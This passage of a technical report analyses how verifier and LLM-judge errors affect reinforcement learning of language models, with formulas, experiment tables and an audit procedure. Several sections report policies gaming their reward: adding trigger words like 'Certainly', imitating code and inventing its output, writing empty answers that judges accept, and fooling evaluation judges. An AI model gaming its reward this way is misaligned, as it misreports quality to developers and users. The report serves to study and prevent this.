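| 10% | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.25 times | 1.6 times |
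| 20% | 0.6 | 0.36 | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.16 | 2.5 times | 6 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.04 | 5 times | 25 times |

The last two columns differ in whether the developer changes the training settings. If the settings stay the same, each step makes J times as much progress on average, so the policy needs 1/J times as many steps. The extra steps add random drift, because each step is as noisy as before. To make the same progress without more drift, the developer also has to make each step smaller, which raises the number of responses to 1/J² times the original.

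Nunnally's thresholds look strict on this scale. A verifier can flip only 8% of its verdicts and still have a reliability of 0.7, and it must flip less than 3% to reach 0.9.

When verifying a response takes much less compute than writing one, a developer can have three verifiers vote. If each flips 30% of its verdicts independently, the majority is wrong 22% of the time, and J rises from 0.4 to 0.57. Training then needs about three times as many responses as it would with a perfect verifier, down from about six times. But total verifier calls rise by half, because each response needs three. Errors that the verifiers share would reduce the benefit.

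### Why false positives hurt more on hard problems

J is not enough to determine reliability when correct responses are rare. If p is the share of responses that are correct and q is the share that the verifier rewards, the correlation between reward and correctness is:

correlation = J × √(p(1 − p)) / √(q(1 − q))

Suppose the policy solves a problem 10% of the time and the verifier flips 10% of its verdicts. Out of every 100 responses, the verifier rewards 9 of the 10 correct ones and 9 of the 90 wrong ones, so half of the rewarded responses are wrong. The reliability is 0.39, compared with 0.64 when half the responses are correct.

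A verifier with a false-negative rate of 20% and no false positives also has a J of 0.8, but every response it rewards is correct, and its reliability on this problem is 0.78. With a false-positive rate of 20% and no false negatives, nearly two-thirds of the rewarded responses are wrong and the reliability is 0.29. On problems that the policy nearly always solves, false negatives lower reliability more than false positives do.

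### Slower learning or lower final accuracy?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether random errors only delay learning or also change where it ends. They modelled GRPO training on one prompt as a shift of probability between correct and incorrect ways of answering. In the simplest version, the chance of a wrong answer, w, falls at this speed:

speed = η × J × w²(1 − w)² / (standard deviation of the rewards)

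The constant η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether accuracy rises or falls. If J is positive, accuracy eventually reaches 100%, however noisy the verifier is. If J is zero, accuracy doesn't change on average, and if J is negative, accuracy falls to zero.

This result assumes that the policy sometimes produces a correct answer and that the algorithm averages over unlimited samples. It also leaves out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the penalty, training settles where the pull back towards the starting model balances the push from the reward. A lower J weakens that push, so the policy settles at a lower accuracy, which longer training does not raise.

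Rad and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, flipping unit-test verdicts at chosen rates. They used GRPO without the penalty, sampling eight responses per problem and running each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Solved after training | Share of the gain with correct verdicts |
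|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | 100% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | 73% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | 40% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | 23% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% | 8% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% | Accuracy fell |

The gains are roughly proportional to J, as expected if noise slows learning. But training lasted only two passes through the problems, and a permanent loss of accuracy could have produced the same numbers. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the runs were too short to show where accuracy would end up.

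With a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, as the reliability formula predicts. For a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, the formula gives a reliability of 0.27 when all the errors are false negatives and 0.05 when all are false positives. Rad and colleagues instead point to their analysis of late training, in which wrong answers disappear faster if the verifier makes no false negatives. By that analysis, the verifier with only false positives should have done better in the experiment, but it did worse.

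The collapse at a J of −0.1 was far larger than expected from such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suggest that as a model gets worse, it may write longer responses that hit the length limit and receive a reward of zero even when they were on the right track. These extra false negatives would push J further below zero.

### Flipping single responses or whole groups

Random errors with the same rate can have different effects depending on which verdicts change together. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) tested this on simple Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed, and GRPO compared 16 responses per problem. In every noisy setting, each verdict had a 10% chance of being wrong. The table gives the number of training runs and the final average reward on 90 validation problems, scored with correct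 verdicts.

| What changes together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.884 (4 runs) | 0.884 (3 runs) |
| Every verdict in the group | 0.883 (6 runs) | 0.895 (3 runs) |
| One test, for every response in the group | 0.881 (2 runs) | 0.869 (1 run) |
| All three tests for one response | 0.863 (2 runs) | 0.835 (1 run) |
| Nothing (each verdict flips separately) | 0.852 (2 runs) | 0.864 (1 run) |

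For both models, errors shared by the whole group were less harmful than errors on single responses. The samples are too small to estimate the size of the difference, but there are good mathematical reasons to expect a difference.

Flipping every verdict in a group turns each reward r into 1 − r, which reverses every advantage. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is the correct one multiplied by (1 − f) − f = 1 − 2f = J. A flipped group pushes the policy in the opposite direction to the correct update, and later updates with correct verdicts can undo the damage. Flips on single responses also push the policy in directions unrelated to correctness.

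The difference is greatest when all 16 responses are correct. If the verifier flips the whole group, the rewards are still equal and the policy doesn't change. If it flips each response independently with a probability of 10%, there is an 81% chance that at least one correct response gets a reward of zero. When exactly one does, its advantage is close to −4, which pushes the policy strongly away from a correct answer. All-correct groups become common as a policy improves, so independent errors could do more damage late in training.

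Plesner and colleagues then varied the rate of whole-group flips for Qwen3 8B. The differences below are between averages of two evaluations near the end of training, on a scale where 100 points means passing every test.

| Groups flipped | J | Difference from correct verdicts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | −0.6 points | −3.0 to 1.8 |
| 20% | 0.6 | −0.6 points | −2.9 to 1.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | −2.0 points | −4.2 to 0.2 |
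| 40% | 0.2 | −8.4 points | −13.1 to −3.8 |

Training with correct verdicts raised the score by about 40 points, so even the loss at 30% is small in comparison. But the intervals are wide enough to allow a loss of nearly three points at 20%. They also cover only the variation between training runs, and the results could differ on other problems.

Part of the 40-point gain had little to do with correctness. Responses without a code block received a penalty of −0.25, which the noise never changed. Untrained models often ran out of space before finishing an answer, so they could improve just by learning to finish. In a variant that decided false positives and false negatives separately for each group, setting both rates to 50% gave a J of zero, but the score still peaked at 0.78, up from 0.49 before training. The experiment therefore probably overstates how well a model can learn to program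 correctly from noisy verdicts.

The noise also had many chances to average out, because the model saw each of the 374 training problems about 33 times, with a new random decision each time. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, the model saw each problem twice. This may partly explain why the gain fell by about 5% here with a J of 0.4, but by more than half in their experiment with a J of 0.3. The two experiments also used different models and problems, and had different patterns of error.

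### Why experiments disagree about the limit

One of the highest reported tolerances for wrong rewards comes from Lv and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi include in their survey. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with PPO and flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. At 50% the model did not learn. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30% of the questions had flipped rewards, which gives a J of 0.4 and should only have slowed learning.

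Llama did not show the same weakness in Plesner and colleagues' programming test. Its peak scores with whole-group flips ranged from 0.64 to 0.68, close to the 0.66 it reached with correct verdicts. By the end of training, its scores had fallen well below those peaks, with or without noise. Each noisy setting had only one run, so the test doesn't show that Llama is robust. But it does suggest that the collapse in mathematics depended on more than the model and the error rate.

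Training settings also matter. Gupta and Joshi report that El Mansouri and colleagues found that independent flips lowered results by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and no clipping, the usual limit on how far one update can change the policy. In a short follow-up test, restoring clipping raised the result with noisy rewards by about six points.

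Qwen models may make noise look less harmful than it is. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. This may be because Qwen had seen the test during its original training. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers also suspect that clipping strengthens tendencies the model already has. Lv and colleagues' model didn't learn from random rewards, so this effect doesn't account for their result. But 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model, so it's risky to apply the limits they found to other models.

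Developers who know a verifier's error rates can partly correct for them. Dividing the reward signal by J restores its average size but increases the noise by the same factor, so the correction becomes unstable as J approaches zero. Gupta and Joshi report that, with real verifiers, such corrections have added 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward, and up to 6.7 points with reward models.

### Real verifiers on the same scale

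Gupta and Joshi's survey gives error rates for several verifiers, from which we can calculate J. The last two rows are for a weak judge that checked responses against lists of criteria. Its error rates are measured against the verdicts of a panel of stronger models.

| Verifier and task | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
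| Language model, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B reward model, mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Weak judge, medical criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak judge, scientific criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

If their errors were random, all of these verifiers could train a model, given enough time. But in another study in the survey, real judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than before training, while those with 92% or more improved it. If half the responses were correct, an accuracy of 81% would mean a J of 0.62, and random errors at that rate should slow learning without reversing it. Real judges, however, tend to make similar mistakes on similar responses, so a policy can learn to produce more of the responses they overrate.

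## What happens when the trained model learns to trigger the judge's errors?

When the trained model learns to write responses that the judge overrates, the judge's scores keep rising while true quality stalls or falls. This can happen even if the judge has a high reliability coefficient, because the coefficient is measured on a fixed set of responses, and training changes which responses the model writes.

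### Why a reliability coefficient can't limit the damage

Suppose one in 1,000 of a policy's responses contains a stock phrase. These responses are on average five points worse than the others, but the judge adds eight points for the phrase, so it scores them three points higher on average. Apart from this bonus, the judge's scores are true quality (variance 1) plus random noise (variance 0.25). If every judge in a reliability study adds the eight points, the study counts them as signal, as in the earlier example of judges that all prefer longer answers.

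| Responses with the phrase | Reliability from repeated calls | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.1% | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.93 | −0.55 |

At first, the phrase is too rare to affect either figure much. But training makes high-scoring responses more likely. With the simplified update used earlier and a step size of 0.1, the phrase would spread to half of all responses in about 30 steps. The judge would then look more reliable than before, although its scores would now favour worse responses.

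*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) proves a related result about choosing the best of K candidates for each task. A correlation r between an evaluator's scores and real outcomes, pooled over all tasks, limits the possible loss only if 1 − r² is below about 2.92/K. With 15 candidates and a correlation of 0.9, an evaluator could still pick a worthless candidate over a perfect one on every task. This is a worst case. In Viola's simulations with random errors, the loss that the correlation allowed was 31 to 180 times the actual loss. The worst case is more relevant to training because training steers the policy towards whatever the judge overrates.

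### Overoptimising a reward model

Researchers call this problem overoptimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the stage at which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, then optimised a policy against each of those. The true reward rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

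They measured how far the policy had moved with KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If d is its square root, these formulas fitted the change in true reward:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the gain is zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it held for samples of up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could be optimised against further before the true reward fell.

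Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the fall, because it would only have made the real gain smaller than it looked, as in Wen and colleagues' analysis. Gao and colleagues think the fall happened mainly because the policy began to write responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in those data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped improving the answers.

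Later work found the same problem in other settings. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, true reward also rises and then falls in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Frick and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling on programming problems overoptimises many publicly tested reward models. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

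### Measuring overoptimisation directly

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, turned these curves into a single number for each reward model. They used each of 14 reward models to choose the best of up to 1,024 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. As the number of answers grew, they tracked the reward model's score for the chosen answers and the share that were correct. Their measure is the area between these two curves divided by the area under the curve for correct answers, so zero means that the curves coincide.

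The measure explained more than 70% of the variance in the reward models' results after PPO training, and it was also closely related to their best-of-64 results. But it requires more than 500,000 generated answers per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for similarly informative tests that needed fewer answers.

Reward models' scores on tests that compared a human-written solution with a wrong answer from an early version of GPT-4 barely predicted overoptimisation, explaining about 3% of the variance for one of the two policies. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could distinguish them by length alone. Scores on tests that compared three correct and three incorrect answers from a variety of models explained 94%.

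However, the test that best predicted overoptimisation was not the best predictor of PPO results. Kim and colleagues therefore advise developers to use the measure as a check on a benchmark, not as the goal. It may also miss responses that the policy starts to write only during training, because all the answers come from the untrained policy.

### Random errors and errors the policy can trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error under controlled conditions in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and deliberately added errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. The table gives the share of 500 new problems that each model solved on a single attempt.

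| Verifier's errors | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
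| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, as the theory based on J predicts, though OLMo ended 13.5 points lower when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. Systematic rejections of correct answers also mostly delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered the rejections. In an extreme test where the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and went on to learn arithmetic.

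Systematically accepting wrong answers did far more damage. When the judge rewarded the word "Certainly", the models put it in front of mostly sound reasoning. Once every response contained the word, every response earned the full reward and learning plateaued. When the judge rewarded "python", the models imitated computer code and made up the program's output. Training reinforced this behaviour, and accuracy collapsed.

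The failure was hard to predict from the initial error rate, because few wrong responses contained "python" at first. J therefore started out high, but it fell to about zero once nearly every response contained the word. Egashira and colleagues also tried accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers the verifier accepted, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the reward now pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate.

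### Plateau, collapse or no effect

To find out what makes a trigger harmful, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo with 51 different three-word triggers, one per run. For each trigger they recorded how often it appeared in the untrained model's responses. They also calculated its "conditional advantage", which is the average advantage of the responses that contain it, using correct verdicts. A positive value means that these responses are correct more often than average. Four examples show the pattern:

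| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The first two phrases are part of ordinary correct working, so they spread along with it and training plateaued. The last two tended to appear in worse responses. "Reason step by" was common enough to spread, and the model began repeating the instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" was rarer, and the model learned to answer correctly without it. Each trigger had only one run, and all of them started at frequencies between 5% and 15%, so the results don't show at what point well below that range a trigger becomes dangerous.

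How often the trigger is rewarded also matters. When "python" got a wrong response the reward only half the time, the models didn't exploit it and learned almost normally. At 80%, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse, probably because correct answers kept a small advantage even after the trigger had spread. They received a reward of 1, while wrong answers with the trigger averaged 0.8, or 1 when the trigger worked every time, which left correct answers with no advantage.

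These patterns held across three repeated runs, two other training algorithms and a model with 32 billion parameters. But simple arithmetic with planted triggers is much tidier than real training, where a judge may have many flaws that depend on the prompt as well as the response.

### Error rates change as the policy improves

A judge can also get worse because the answers get better. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models checked one another's answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems without seeing the correct answers, and stronger models' mistakes were harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier's rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model writing them got stronger. J can't exceed this rate, so the verifier would give very little signal for training a strong model.

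Zhou and colleagues compared different models, so their results only suggest what happens as one model improves during training. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes some evidence from training runs. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with a weak judge that checked medical answers against lists of criteria. Among the criteria the judge newly counted as met, the share it got wrong rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge. Another study, by He and colleagues, used a model's own majority answer as the reward. In one run, the accuracy of that reward fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps while the reward itself kept rising.

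### Failures with real judges

Policies also find errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu in which five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into responses that had no content but that the judge still accepted. The behaviour became fixed within about 170 steps. In another case from the survey, 94% of a policy's outputs became the same few words, with no answer.

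A leaderboard may not reveal the problem. Liu and colleagues, whose work the survey also covers, trained policies against judges that reason before giving a verdict. The policies learned to write responses that also fooled the separate judge used for evaluation, and they won 89.6% of their comparisons in the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2.

Similar failures occur without any change to a model's weights. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running systems that automatically rewrite prompts and keep the versions that score best. In one early prototype, the search removed a judge's scoring instructions. The testing software could no longer read the judge's replies, so it filled in a middling score each time, and those scores happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's real ones. Wahi concludes that such a search selects for an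 evaluator's errors instead of averaging them away. Wahi's report covers one developer's systems, so it can't show how common these failures are.

### Errors that did little harm

Many systematic errors are too hard for the policy to exploit. When Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept any response whose length fell within a narrow range, the models struggled to exploit the error, and in most settings it only delayed learning. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger had no effect on it. But it plateaued much lower than the main Qwen model when the trigger was "Certainly", and it collapsed under most of the near-miss rules.

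Errors that depend on the problem can also be harmless. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the tests for some programming problems were too weak to catch wrong solutions. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems, and the share of wrongly accepted solutions did not grow over 800 steps. The policy could not choose which problems it received, so it could not learn a general way to exploit the weak tests.

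In another experiment from the survey, researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies never exploited two of the biases and took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit the others. A short trial run could therefore end before the policy finds a flaw that would ruin a longer run.

### What limits the damage

The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to:

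starting probability × e^(score/λ)

A weak penalty lets a high score outweigh a low starting probability. The table applies the formula to the invented stock phrase.

| Penalty strength (λ) | Responses with the phrase | Change in judge's score | Change in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 2% | +1.1 | +0.9 |
| 0.5 | 29% | +2.9 | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 96% | +6.2 | −1.4 |

A strong penalty keeps the phrase rare, but it also limits real improvement. The best penalty strength depends on how common the phrase is and how much the judge overrates it, which a developer usually doesn't know.

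Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the true reward was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds, the penalty can stop a policy before its true reward starts to fall, but can't increase the highest true reward it can reach.

Collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model can, in theory, raise the true reward. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β × d × log k to the true reward. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

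*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) advocates another approach, using several reward models. This helps only where their errors differ. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

Developers can also train a judge to resist known exploits. Li, Wu and Liu did this and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred in their experiments. A new search still found inputs that fooled the improved judges between 9% and 31% of the time.

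Occasional correct verdicts help more reliably with some errors than with others. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier for one step in every ten, most of the runs that had plateaued were only delayed. The "python" runs still collapsed at that rate, and stopped collapsing only with a perfect verifier on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept writing the trigger, but they learned to combine it with correct answers. Few developers have correct verdicts for half of their training steps, but a smaller number of verdicts, from people or a trusted check, can still show them when true quality stops rising so they can stop training there.

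## When does agreement on a leaderboard justify using a judge on single responses?

A good leaderboard result justifies using a judge on single responses only if the judge can also tell apart responses to the same prompt. The responses used to test the judge must resemble those the policy writes, its scores must be fine enough to avoid most ties, and the policy must be unable to learn to trigger the judge's errors. Leaderboard scores don't show whether these conditions hold, so a team has to test the judge on the policy's own responses. Landesberg likewise argues that a judge can get averages right without getting the order within a prompt right, and vice versa.

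### Where the inference breaks down

Suppose a judge recognises each model's style and scores answers by the model's reputation. It gives every answer from model A about 8 and every answer from model B about 6, with small random differences. If A is better, the judge ranks the two models correctly. But when A writes four answers to one prompt, the judge's ranking of them depends only on the random differences, so best-of-four sampling does no better than picking an answer at random.

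A judge can also pass a test because the test responses vary more in quality than the policy's do. Suppose the judge's errors have a standard deviation of one point. In a test set written by strong and weak models, true quality has a standard deviation of two points, so the judge's reliability is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.80 and it picks the better of two responses 85% of the time. If the true quality of one policy's responses to a prompt has a standard deviation of half a point, the judge's reliability falls to 0.25/1.25 = 0.20 and it picks the better response 65% of the time.

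Testing a judge on easy questions can also overstate how well it will do on hard ones. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) measured how often a judge ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one to the same question. The judge did much better on questions that the models writing the answers often got right, even when the ratio of right to wrong answers shown stayed the same.

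Ties can make even an error-free judge useless for choosing among a model's answers. Suppose a judge correctly passes or fails each answer. Model A passes 90% of the time and model B 80%, so the judge ranks A first. If A writes four answers to a prompt, each with an independent 90% chance of passing, all four pass 66% of the time. When they do, the judge's verdicts don't distinguish an excellent answer from a barely adequate one. This doesn't matter if users care only about whether an answer passes.

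Suppose a judge is perfect except that it gives full marks to an answer consisting of a single colon. No model on the leaderboard submits that answer, so the judge correctly ranks both the models and ordinary responses. But a policy that happened to output a lone colon during training could learn to write nothing else. Gupta and Joshi report that some real judges accept a lone colon. In one experiment from their survey, single symbols and stock openings raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for Llama 3 70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. The danger is smaller in best-of-n sampling with few candidates, because the model doesn't learn from the scores.

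### A poor leaderboard judge can be a good reward

A judge that ranks models badly can still be a good reward signal, so a bad ranking alone is not a reason to reject it. Suppose systems A, B and C have true average quality 7, 6 and 5, and an otherwise accurate judge adds three points to everything C writes. The judge ranks C first with 8, which puts two of the three pairs in the wrong order. But if a developer uses this judge to train C, every response gets the same three extra points, so the differences between the scores are still correct.

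The earlier example with invented variance components shows the same thing. Raising the judge-by-system variance from 0.005 to 0.05 would lower the coefficient for ranking systems from 0.89 to 0.50 but leave the coefficient for choosing between one policy's responses at 0.33.

Large constant biases are common in real judges. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges mark 977 Portuguese student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The strictest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average, but all 12 correlated similarly with the human marks, from 0.47 to 0.56. A constant difference in strictness would not change the order of the essays.

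A bias cancels only if it is the same for every response. If a judge scores system C higher for using bullet points, and C uses them in only some of its responses, training C on the judge's scores will make it use them more. A judge's strictness can also vary with quality. Sunkavalli found that on two of four sets of English essays, judges compressed the scale by marking strong essays more harshly than weak ones. This keeps the essays in order but shrinks the gaps between them.

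The same judge or panel also has to score every response in a group. Rotating judges works well on a leaderboard, but rotating them among responses to one prompt would turn their differences in strictness into errors. With Sunkavalli's variance estimates for the Portuguese essays, scoring each essay with one call to the same judge gives a reliability of 0.72 for comparing essays on one prompt. Sending each essay to a randomly chosen judge would lower it to 0.59.

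### An audit on the policy's own responses

To test a judge for use as a reward, a team could take 200 training prompts, have the current policy write four responses to each, and have three judges score every response twice, which takes 4,800 judge calls. The policy should use the same temperature and length limit as in training. The team would then collect trusted labels, such as careful human ratings or checks against known answers, for all four responses to 100 of the prompts. If the labels are human ratings, a second person should independently rate the responses to 50 of those prompts. These numbers are only an example.

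Some checks need no labels. For each judge, the team can count how often two responses tie, how often all four get the same score, and how many calls fail. Failures are easy to miss. Anand found that some judges returned empty replies because the token limit left no room for their reasoning. The team can also reword the judge's instructions slightly and see whether the scores change. Choi and colleagues recommend testing this kind of stability before comparing a judge with people. That order saves labels, although an unstable judge may still be usable if the team averages several calls.

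Next, the team estimates the variance components from three mean squares, calculated within each prompt and pooled over all 200. With three judges and two calls each, their expected values are:

- for repeated calls: call noise
- for judge by response: call noise + 2 × judge by response
- for responses: call noise + 2 × judge by response + 6 × response

Suppose the mean squares are 0.12, 0.48 and 1.38. The variance components are then 0.12 for call noise, (0.48 − 0.12)/2 = 0.18 for the judge-by-response interaction, and (1.38 − 0.48)/6 = 0.15 for responses. These are the same components as in the invented example, so one call to one judge has a reliability of 0.33. The team can use them to predict the reliability of any other number of judges and calls.

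The team uses the labelled prompts to check whether the judges' scores track quality, computing each judge's within-prompt correlation, its recovery and how often it prefers the better of two responses, counting a tie as half right. If responses are simply right or wrong, the team also computes the false-positive and false-negative rates. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole prompts, because responses to the same prompt are not independent. With 100 prompts and four responses each, a correlation of 0.4 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. With 24 prompts, as in Landesberg's test on a single model's answers, the interval would be about 0.2 to 0.6.

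If the judge uses a checklist, the team should count the errors on each line. Zhu found that five of 130 lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so rewriting those five might remove more than a quarter of the errors.

A random sample will probably miss rare exploits. If one response in 1,000 contains a phrase that the judge badly overrates, a sample of 400 has only a 33% chance of including one. The team should also generate many more responses, read the highest-scoring ones, and try known tricks such as empty answers and stock openings. It should leave these hand-picked cases out of the correlations because they would distort the results. Even this search can miss exploits. Gupta and Joshi describe a reward model that withstood a deliberate search for inputs that would fool it, yet a policy still learned to exploit it during training.

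### When to repeat the audit

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Some policies have collapsed within a few hundred steps, so a team should also label a small new sample at checkpoints in between to see when true quality stops rising.

A new version of the judge also needs a new test. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of model versions and found that average marks shifted by 19 to 133 points. Rescoring the same 20 essays with the new version would have detected each of the four largest shifts at least 86% of the time, while detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. One model became unavailable during the study, so a team should also have a replacement judge ready.

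A shift in the judge's average score doesn't matter if the reward only compares responses to the same prompt. In that case, the team should keep complete groups of responses, rescore them with the new version of the judge, and check whether the order within each group has changed. The shift does matter if training uses a fixed pass mark or mixes old and new scores in the same group.

### Correcting for unreliable labels

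Human ratings contain errors too, which make a judge look worse than it is. Suppose only half of the variance in the labels for one prompt's responses is true quality, so one label has a reliability of 0.5. If the label errors are unrelated to the judge's scores, they don't change the covariance between labels and scores. But they double the variance of the labels, which multiplies their standard deviation by 1.41 and so divides the correlation by 1.41:

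observed correlation = true correlation × √(label reliability)

Even a perfect judge would therefore have an observed correlation of only √0.5, or about 0.71. If a judge's observed correlation is 0.42, its estimated true correlation is 0.42/0.71 = 0.59.

Recovery needs the same correction if scores and errors follow normal distributions. The response with the best label ranks first partly because of random error in its label, so the labels overstate the gain from perfect selection.

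The correlation between the two people's ratings, after each prompt's average is subtracted from both sets, estimates the reliability of a single rating. If that reliability is 0.5, averaging the two ratings raises it to 0.67, and a perfect judge's scores would have a correlation of 0.82 with the averaged ratings.

Correcting for a rater's unreliability can make a large difference, as Sunkavalli's English essays show. On one set, the best judge's marks had a correlation of 0.69 with one trained rater's, while a second trained rater's marks had a correlation of 0.62 with the first's. If 0.62 is the reliability of one rater, the judge's corrected correlation is 0.69/√0.62, or 0.88. This figure is somewhat inflated because the judge was the best of 11.

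The correction is sensitive to errors in the estimated reliability. An observed correlation of 0.42 becomes 0.71 if the label reliability is 0.35, but 0.52 if it is 0.65. The correction also assumes that the judge and the people make unrelated errors. If both overrate long answers, the corrected figure will be too high. The team shouldn't correct for the judge's noise, because that noise affects which responses users receive.

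### What repeated calls buy

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare the same two good answers to each of 29 tasks 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority for that task. Most tasks were much more stable, but the average was 23.6% on the 15 least stable.

A majority vote of three calls matched the 50-call majority about 90% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11 calls. On the 15 least stable tasks, reaching 90% took 15 calls, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the rate of minority verdicts without extra calls, from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

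Yagubyan attributes the remaining instability to small variations in how the service runs the models. But the order of the two answers also varied at random between calls, so position bias could explain some of the instability. A team can test this by running each order separately.

Both judges also scored each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The reliability of a single score was 0.58 for GPT-4o mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1 mini, and averaging three calls should raise these figures to 0.81 and 0.91. These figures measure how well a judge reproduces its own scores across answers to different tasks. They overstate how reliably it can choose between two answers to one task, because they include differences between tasks and the judge's own preferences. The average gap between the two answers was 0.19 points for GPT-4o mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1 mini, while repeated scores for one answer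 had a standard deviation of about 0.6. With a gap of 0.36 and that standard deviation, scoring each answer once would match the order of the judge's long-run averages only about two-thirds of the time.

The judges Sunkavalli tested were steadier. For nine of the 12, a single call reproduced the judge's own marks with a reliability of at least 0.8, and the other three needed two calls to reach that level. But averaging three calls did not make the judges as accurate as trained people. On three of the four English sets, even the best judge's marks were further from one human rater's than the second human rater's were. Part of that gap came from a difference in strictness, which would cancel out when comparing essays on the same prompt.

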